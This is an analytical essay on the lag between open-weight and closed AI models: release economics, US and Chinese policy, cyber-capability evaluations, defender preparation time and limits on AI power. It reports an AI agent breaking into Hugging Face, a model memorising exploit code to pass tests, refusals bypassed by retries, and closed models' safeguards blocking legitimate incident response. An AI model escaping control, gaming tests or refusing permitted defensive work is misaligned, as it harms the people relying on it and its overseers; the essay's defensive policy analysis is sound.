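When a developer releases a model's weights, its main loss is revenue from customers who buy the same model elsewhere. On the day Meta published Muse Spark Open, seven other companies were selling access to it. They had not paid to train it, so they could charge less than a developer that had to recover that cost.

The better a model is, the more revenue a company loses by releasing its weights. A model a year behind the leaders would attract few paying customers anyway, but one near the frontier could earn a lot if it stayed closed. This gives followers a reason to become less open as they catch up. Meta closed Muse Spark when it was only two months behind, and Moonshot tightened its licence with K3, which nearly matched the leaders. But this incentive has not determined what every company does. Moonshot went on to publish K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba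 opened a version of its largest model after years of keeping such models closed.

The cost of training affects the decision indirectly. A company has already paid to train a model by the time it decides whether to publish it, so that cost is the same either way. The decision depends on whether the model would earn enough to pay for the next one. If a model would earn $300 million closed and $200 million published, its earnings could pay for a $250 million successor only if the company kept it closed.

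| Cost of the next model | Left over if closed | Left over if published |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| $250 million | $50 million | −$50 million |

Publishing costs the company $100 million in both rows. It can afford that at the lower training cost, but at the higher one it needs another source of money, such as cloud profits, advertising, investors or the state. As training costs rise, open release should therefore be increasingly left to companies with large outside income, such as Meta, Alibaba, Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Moonshot depends on investors, and DeepSeek on its owner.

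Better training methods make it cheaper to reach a given level of capability. Meta reported that Muse Spark needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick to reach the same capabilities. A company content to publish a model well behind the frontier might therefore spend less each year. Developers of the strongest open-weight models benefit less because they put the savings into making their models better. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2, which was released a year earlier.

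Publishing weights also lets competitors study and build on a model. RedMonk partly attributes the American developers' reluctance to a fear that rivals will distil their models. A company can limit access to a closed model or ban suspicious accounts, but it can do neither once the weights are public.

### American policy towards open weights

The American government has treated open-weight models as both an asset and a threat. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* reports that *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's 2025 strategy, describes them as strategically valuable. In April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of using distillation to steal American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale".

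The launch of Kimi K3 turned this into a dispute about whether American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had already examined whether to put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a government licence to use their technology. Less than a week after K3 came out, Kratsios and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated a ban, sanctions and other penalties, according to RedMonk. Bessent tied the sanctions to proof that the companies had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

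Two days later, an association of small startups came out against a ban. Two days after that, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories warned policymakers against weakening competition and driving more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation also signed.

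Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were missing from the first list of signatories. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, and by the end of the week the list had 235 names. Anthropic had long argued that the main problem with open-weight models is the danger of releasing them without safeguards, though RedMonk points out that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question.

The letter is weak evidence that its signatories will publish their own best models. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware that people need to run open models, and Hugging Face hosts the models. Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, so they gave up little by signing. The letter does show that an American ban would have gone against the interests of many large American companies, which may explain why it hasn't happened. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026)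 found in mid-October that the government had not put any of the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. It described a narrower approach of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped that this would discourage companies from using the models without a formal restriction, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI.

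All these measures target the use of Chinese models in the United States and would not stop Chinese companies from publishing them. Anyone can copy published weights, so a ban would mainly affect companies that obey it. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on published weights work only at certain points, because developers lose control of the files once they publish them.

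An effective ban would therefore not change the worldwide lag but would lengthen the lag for American businesses. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was 91 days behind on 1 December 2026 and Ergo was 175 days behind, so a company restricted to American models would have been almost three months further behind. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign models, arguing that the goal should be for American open models to be the best in the world.

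### The exemption from government testing

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain AI models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August, the White House showed the leading companies a framework for these tests. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relays American press reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which developers submit voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt, though the government may review them later if their capabilities improve sharply.

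The Next Web also reported that the framework did not cover open models. The White House did not plan to publish the text, so both accounts depend on people who had seen it or heard about it.

The obvious weakness of the exemption is that testing before release would be more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones of the same ability, because nobody can withdraw published weights. The best defence of the exemption is that American open-weight models were well behind the closed frontier in August, so the government would already have tested stronger models, but this defence gets weaker as the lag shrinks.

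The framework could also shorten the public lag by delaying closed releases. The effect is probably well under a month, because a company can prepare its launch while the government runs its tests.

### Chinese support and its limits

China's government has supported open release with money and public statements. According to RedMonk, an $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. RedMonk also links open-weight models to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by The Next Web, thinks Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

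State money makes it easier for the companies to keep publishing weights as training gets more expensive, but cost remains a problem. Eight billion dollars spread over several companies and years is small compared with what the leading American companies spend, and RedMonk doubts that anyone can tell how far the support will extend as costs rise.

Government support also makes future releases vulnerable to a change of policy in Beijing. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so such a change could stop many releases at once. If Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had all stopped publishing after K3.1 Pro, the weights already online would have remained available, but the lag would have grown until a developer elsewhere published something better.

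## The lag in cyber capability and the time it gives defenders

The lag matters most for capabilities that can do serious harm, and researchers have measured it more closely for hacking than for any other. During 2026, two government institutes, Epoch AI and several companies compared how well open-weight and closed models break into computer systems. Most of their estimates of the lag fall between four and seven months. Defenders can use that time to fix their systems before attackers can download an equally capable model, but how much time they get also depends on who can run the model and how fast defenders work.

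### Single skills and whole networks

AISI published its first comparison in July 2026. It used two methods to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight models it thought most likely to lead in hacking.

AISI tested models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and allowed five attempts at each task. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background who know little about security, eight normally require more than ten years in the field, and the rest fall in between. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier, and it kept up at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

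A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 machines, and its 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI averaged the number of steps each model completed over ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not a leading model for hacking. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on the range, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits only GLM-5.2.

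AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The step count also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. But CAISI's hacking tests support the shorter figure, since they also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6.

### Kimi K3

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a few days before Moonshot published the model's weights. ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model gets partial credit for each stage it reaches in exploiting a flaw. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

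| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the range, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the range, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models. CAISI had run ExploitBench on closed models two weeks earlier, and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 57. Both models date from April, so K3 had not reached the April frontier on this test by July. The joint assessment does not give the lag in months. The institutes used a method based on item response theory to calculate K3's overall cyber score, which has a wide margin of error because it uses only ExploitBench.

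K3's single complete attack may matter more than its average. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But ten runs give only a very rough estimate of the true rate. A real company would also be harder to attack repeatedly than the simulated network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

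UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions that block many hacking requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker without special access may therefore already get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model.

### How much an attacker can spend

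Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's task-length method to hacking. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm used 291 tasks and tested them with ten professional security experts. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of the tasks that models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could complete tasks about half as long as closed models could at the same time.

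The researchers also raised the limit on the number of tokens a model could use from two million to ten million, which increased the task length for GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the measured pace, that gain equals about ten months of progress, longer than the lag. Open-weight models may gain less from a bigger budget than this closed model did, but the extra tokens cost little. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run on its range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Measuring the lag with equal budgets can therefore understate what a patient attacker could do with an open-weight model.

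### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and evaluators disagree about how far behind it was. Anthropic's researchers put it close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the main result was on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is well within chance. On a harder private benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, the lag was between four and five months.

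Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, so its result needs checking against others. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14 per cent of Anthropic's attempts, while the strongest closed models in the joint British and American test reached the worst outcome on about half the flaws. The two tests probably used different setups, and a setup that limits both models in a comparison would make them look more alike than they are.

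Barry found a longer lag. On Epoch AI's combined index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, they reached that score in January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, also found a longer lag. Each of its 13 scenarios requires a model to plan and carry out an attack in several dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released about eight months before GLM-5.3. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed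 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

Irregular also found that tests based on flaws in public software can be unreliable. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined on one such test, GLM-5.3 used code memorised from its training data. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the measured lag is unclear.

These results are compatible if GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview at turning particular flaws into exploits but not at hacking in general. GLM-5.2 showed a similar split between its results on narrow tasks and on the range. A fair estimate of the lag seems to be four to five months for turning particular flaws into exploits and six to eight months for carrying out a whole attack.

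| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Several | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Range | More than 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Range | Just under 7 |
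| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | 4 |
| Anthropic, reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, against Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Irregular, reported by Help Net Security | GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage scenarios, counted from GPT-5.2 | About 8 |

AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and the summer of 2026. AISI hasn't published the 2025 results model by model, so outsiders can't check how much of the change comes from the choice of models. The estimates for GLM-5.3 give no sign that the lag kept shrinking into the autumn.

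### Why the lag differs by domain

Evaluators disagree on whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in other skills. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking, six to seven months in the autumn against a general lag of four months in the spring.

Timing explains part of this. Closed models' hacking skill jumped in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's general estimate covers January to May, so most of it predates that jump, while its hacking estimate came six months after it. The lag in a domain tends to lengthen when closed models have just made a large gain there, because followers need time to respond.

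Developers also put different amounts of effort into different skills, and closed laboratories' filters make hacking harder to distil than ordinary programming.

The lag can also vary between hacking tasks. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well models find one common type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see something. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and the best Claude model 37. Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, said that Mythos Preview's real strength was building working exploits, and that no open-weight model was close to it there. GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later and may have changed that. Dennison also said that the software around a model, which directs it to the relevant code, had affected Semgrep's results more than the choice of model.

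Nobody seems to have published a comparable lag for biology, where people worry that a model could help someone make a pathogen. The nearest thing is an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, but gives no separate figure for biology. Refusals make such comparisons difficult. Opus 4.7 declined so many hacking requests that SaferAI couldn't finish that benchmark with it, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but scored only how readily and in how much detail the model answered, not whether it was right. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities, so governments have little evidence to use in preparing for biological misuse.

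### Preparation time

Preparation time is the period between a dangerous capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in a downloadable one. AISI gives it as one reason to measure the lag. While only the developer controls the capability, defenders with access to the closed model can use it to look for weaknesses and fix them.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that society should expect dangerous AI capabilities to spread and should use the time before they do, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. In her view, governments might control the frontier by tracking the few computing clusters able to train the strongest models, but controlling a fixed level of capability is harder. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid, for example, stays equally dangerous while the cost of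 reproducing it falls every year. To prevent it from ever spreading, a government would have to monitor more and more people and computers, with less and less success. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued that society needs to adapt to the risks of AI.

Many of the preparations Toner suggests don't involve AI. Operators of critical infrastructure could get help improving their security, and governments could plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she mentions screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease outbreaks. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

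Toner's buffer can be longer than the lag because it begins when people can clearly forecast a capability. If evaluators can clearly forecast it three months before the closed release and open-weight models match it four months after that release, society has seven months to prepare. Toner would lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and limited measures that delay the spread. She counts the normal practice of keeping the strongest models closed for a while as one such measure.

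She admits that the strategy could fail. Several dangers might arrive at once, or the necessary changes might take too long. Someone could also discover a technique that makes already published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, because society has no experience of adapting to systems that escape human control.

### Four dates behind one figure

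A lag of six months compares the dates of two releases. Someone planning a defence needs four dates:

1. the closed release, when a developer first makes a model with the capability available;
2. publication of the weights of a comparable model;
3. the day a particular attacker can run that model;
4. the day defences are working on the systems that need them.

The time to spare follows from the intervals between them:

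time to spare = lag + attacker's set-up time − defenders' preparation

If the lag is six months and an attacker needs another month to get the model running, defenders have seven months to prepare. If they need nine, they will be two months late.

The set-up time depends on the attacker's resources. Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes of weights would fill more than 60 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. A government or large company might already have the 64 specialised chips recommended for running it, and a criminal group with money could rent them. Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the closed frontier by up to a year. If the open-weight lag is four months, someone who depends on a home computer may have to wait up to eight months after the weights are published for a model of similar capability that they can run.

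A smaller version of the model is sometimes enough. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used one, GLM-5.3-Flash, to build a working exploit from two known flaws in Chrome. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40.

An attacker may not have to wait for the weights. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published them, and K3's safeguards did not stop the British and American testers from carrying out their attacks. Moonshot could have watched for misuse and banned accounts then, though.

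A security fix protects people only once they install it, so defenders often finish later than it seems. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six recent releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help an attacker who builds an exploit before users get the update.

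### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Suppose an attacker needs a week to start running a comparable open-weight model on rented chips, and defenders finish their work eight months after the announcement. The table gives the outcome for the shortest and longest lags AISI has reported, and one in between.

| | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
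|---|---|---|---|
| Closed release | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Comparable weights online | 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 | 7 February 2027 |
| Attacker can run the model | 14 August 2026 | 14 November 2026 | 14 February 2027 |
| Defences in place | 7 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
| Result for defenders | 115 days late | 23 days late | 69 days early |

If Epoch AI's finding about consumer hardware still holds, someone could run a comparable model on a gaming computer by April 2027.

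If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in August, the events of 2026 fit the four-month column. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, agrees with Anthropic that it did, but is much calmer about the consequences. According to SC Media, Anthropic had told outsiders to expect other companies to build such models within six to 12 months, so a match in August was earlier than it forecast. If Barry's six to seven months is the better measure of overall hacking skill, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview would have been expected in October or November, close to the seven-month column. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after all the evaluations described here.

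Under either estimate, defenders had less than the eight months assumed in the table, but they did use the time. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though that count gives little indication of how many fixes had reached users by August.

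Lambert wrote in early October that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, and that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed later that month. Some people called it "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency security teams were strained. By 30 October, Lambert still largely held his view but was nervous about it. More disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws in time, or that attackers are finding them too, so the wave is weak evidence about whether defenders were ready.

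### When defenders need open weights

Publishing weights helps defenders too. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company had to work out what it had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face first tried closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands and looked like an attempted attack. The company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models the tradeoffs of releasing weights, describes the case.

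The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders during an emergency. It doesn't prove that Hugging Face needed open weights, since a provider could have lifted the restrictions for a responder it had identified. Commey notes that nobody compared GLM-5.2 with another model on the same evidence. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested open-weight model ready for work that the hosted models reject.

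Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than the organisations they target. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue also has an interest in open models, because his company depends on people publishing them. The incident supports his view of what skilled defenders can do with open weights, but Hugging Face has far more expertise than a typical hospital.

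The attack also showed that the lag does not always give defenders time to prepare. OpenAI traced the attack mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been running in hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had no time to prepare because the dangerous capability escaped from the laboratory before any release.

### A model of who gains from delay

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one some other way. Well-funded attackers can steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through resellers or use a foreign release, but small defenders often can't. If attackers find a substitute before defenders do, keeping a model closed can hurt defenders more than attackers.

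In the model, members of each group obtain an adequate substitute at a rate λ, so the chance that someone has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after a year 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders have a substitute. Releasing the weights on the first day would give a model to the remaining 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent of defenders, so it would help a larger share of defenders. But low-skilled attackers have almost no other route to such a model, so they would gain nearly its full value.

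Commey also considers giving selected defenders the model early and publishing it later. The early access works only if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the window in years, μ is the rate at which defenders finish, and λ is now the attackers' rate. At Commey's baseline μ of 2.5, defenders take 4.8 months on average. The table uses the lag as the window and compares that speed with one twice as fast.

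| Window | Defenders take 4.8 months on average | Defenders take 2.4 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 72% |
| 7 months | 63% | 81% |
| 10 months | 68% | 83% |

Doubling defenders' speed with a four-month window helps more than giving slow defenders ten months. These percentages are somewhat too low, because Commey's rate for attackers already includes foreign open releases, which also end the window. The conclusion about speed doesn't depend on the exact values. In Commey's more extreme example, slow defenders have a year against attackers who find substitutes quickly, and the chance is only 11 per cent.

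Commey compares release policies using a model that adds together the benefits of wider access, the harm from misuse and the loss from being unable to recall weights. He ran it with 2,048 combinations of inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Immediate open release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then open release | 31.3% |
| Permanent control by the developer | 18.3% |
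| Immediate open release with minimal safeguards | 6.8% |

Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened the input ranges, permanent control came out best in 32.3 per cent of combinations, almost as many as safeguarded open release. The model is more useful for identifying what a reviewer would have to measure.

Commey distinguishes the time between two releases, the time a given attacker needs to get a substitute, and the arrival of a working attack or defence. AISI's figure of four to seven months measures only the first. Nobody has measured how many new attackers a public release would enable, how much extra defensive work it would produce, or how often safeguards block legitimate defenders. Commey therefore recommends ending defenders' head start when they reach concrete milestones, such as tested patches and protected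 systems, instead of on a date fixed in advance.

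## Whether a short lag defeats the separation of capability from power

Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on restricting what a system is allowed to do, however capable it is. A short lag seems to defeat these plans, because a few months later anyone can download a similar model and remove the restrictions. How much this weakens the plans depends on who sets the restrictions.

### Capability, affordances and power

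Capability is what a model can do when someone gives it the tools and permission to try. Affordances are the tools, permissions and connections that a deployer actually gives it. Power is what the resulting system can bring about.

Suppose someone in a company's accounts department asks a model in a chat window how to pay a supplier, and it writes out the steps. The company then connects the same model to its bank account and gives it administrator rights on its network. The model can now pay the supplier, pay the wrong one or delete the department's files. It has far more power than it had in the chat window, although its weights and benchmark scores haven't changed.

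A model confined to a chat window still has some power, since a person can act on its answers. A capable enough model might also expand its own affordances, for instance by finding a password or breaking into another machine. The two positions below differ mainly on how far a system could go in this way.

### Two positions on where the danger lies

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone. On this view, the capability itself is dangerous, and nobody can rely on such a system to stay within the permissions its owners chose.

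Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and describe the feared catastrophe in two steps, in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, which then leads to a loss of human control. They expect capability to keep rising, so they see two places to intervene.

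According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who expect superintelligence see little hope of stopping capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, or getting a powerful system to act as people intend. This is an opponent's summary, and it doesn't name Yudkowsky or Soares. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would intervene earlier, by limiting the power that capable systems get.

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for thinking this feasible. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people using AI. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they put it in charge of a factory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add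 that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

These reasons are good for organisations that want to stay in control, but weaker against a system that behaves well only during trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their essay, describes an opposing camp that expects AI to start a cycle of self-improvement once it can write its own code. If that happened quickly, organisations might not have time for the gradual trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

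### The argument from the lag

The argument against separating capability from power has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer of a closed model can limit its power.
2. After N months, anyone can download an equally capable model.
3. Whoever runs the downloaded model sets their own limits on it.
4. Some of these people will set few limits or none.
5. Therefore, a developer's limits hold at a given level of capability for only about N months.

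Most published estimates put N between three and eight months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this argument and use it to support their own policy. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. They conclude that restricting access gains only those months, which should be used, as Toner also argues, to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The argument therefore doesn't directly refute their position, and is a stronger objection to the expectation that closed developers will keep dangerous capabilities under control indefinitely.

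### What a developer can limit

Even while a model is closed, its developer doesn't usually decide whether a customer connects it to a bank account, and can't always tell what a request is for. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing attack, in which a criminal uses a model to read social media profiles, pick targets and write personal emails. Each task looks innocent, and only the criminal's own software combines them into an attack. A persuasive email could be for marketing or fraud, and nothing in the request shows which.

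A developer could give the model more information about its users to help it judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access it needs. A model with access to everyone's private data would be a new target for thieves.

The first premise is therefore true only of some limits. The table separates them by who sets them.

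| Limit | Who sets it | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, request filters, monitoring, bans | The developer | Holders can remove refusals and avoid the rest |
| Permissions, spending caps, human approval of actions | Whoever deploys the model | Each holder chooses |
| Access to chips | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments | Remains, but weakens as hardware improves |
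| Fraud checks, email filters, passwords, software fixes | Banks, email providers, the organisations under attack | Remains |
| Screening of DNA orders, control of dangerous materials | Suppliers and governments | Remains |

Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for safe deployment include least privilege, automatic shut-offs and making an AI system's actions reversible. Most of these belong in the second row, so they work only if the deployer chooses to apply them. A criminal wouldn't apply them to any model, while a careful hospital could apply them equally well to a closed model or a downloaded one.

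### When an equally capable model becomes usable

The second premise assumes N is the same for every task, but open-weight models seem to lag less at exploiting single flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. Commey likewise defines a substitute as adequate only for a particular capability. The developer's limits therefore lose their effect at different times for different tasks.

They also expire at different times for different people, because set-up times differ and some people can get a similar model another way, such as by theft. Counting from the closed release, this gives

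time the limits hold = the shorter of (time to get a substitute another way) and (N + set-up time)

The next table applies this to three invented cases with an N of six months.

| Who | Another route | Set-up time after publication | Developer's limits hold for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy agency that steals a similar model | 3 months | None | 3 months |
| A criminal group that rents chips | None | 1 month | 7 months |
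| Someone with a gaming computer | None | 8 months | 14 months |

The argument is therefore roughly right about well-funded groups that wait for a public release, but it overestimates how long the developer's limits hold back the spy agency and underestimates how long they hold back a person at home. Hardware costs also limit how many copies of a model a person can run, and so how much they can do with it. These costs delay the end of the developer's limits but don't prevent it. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

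The premise also depends on someone choosing to publish the weights, which the strongest followers may stop doing. That would only delay attackers who have other routes to a substitute. Commey adds up the rates at which attackers can get a substitute by each route. With his illustrative total of 0.95 a year, a sophisticated attacker waits about 12.6 months on average. If published models accounted for half of that rate, ending publication would double the average wait to about 25 months. Attackers with no other route would be shut out for much longer.

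### Holders and their limits

The evidence for the third premise is strong. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model sometimes refused hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved taking a program apart to see how it works, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Some holders will also remove limits without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often fail to detect the change.

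This matters for safety plans that depend on training a model to refuse. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post, criticises an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that relies heavily on the principles Anthropic trains into Claude. The post objects that open models could undermine most or all of the defences he proposes. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* similarly concludes that stopping sophisticated users from misusing models is impractical, and recommends managing the effects instead.

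The fourth premise needs little evidence once many people have the weights. If 10,000 people run a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing every limit, about ten will do so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 in 20,000.

But these ten people control only the model's behaviour and the access they already have. Downloading a model doesn't give someone a bank's administrator password. They can give the model their own accounts, money and computers, but anything more has to come from people or systems that may refuse. For the argument to show that power can't be limited at all, a capable model would have to be able to overcome those refusals reliably.

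### How well outside limits hold

Some outside limits already work at machine speed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), banks use models that flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds, and large email providers catch phishing messages in similar ways. Similarly, a model trained on a power grid's normal readings could detect unusual voltages before equipment failed. None of these defences requires knowing which model the attacker used or whether its weights are public.

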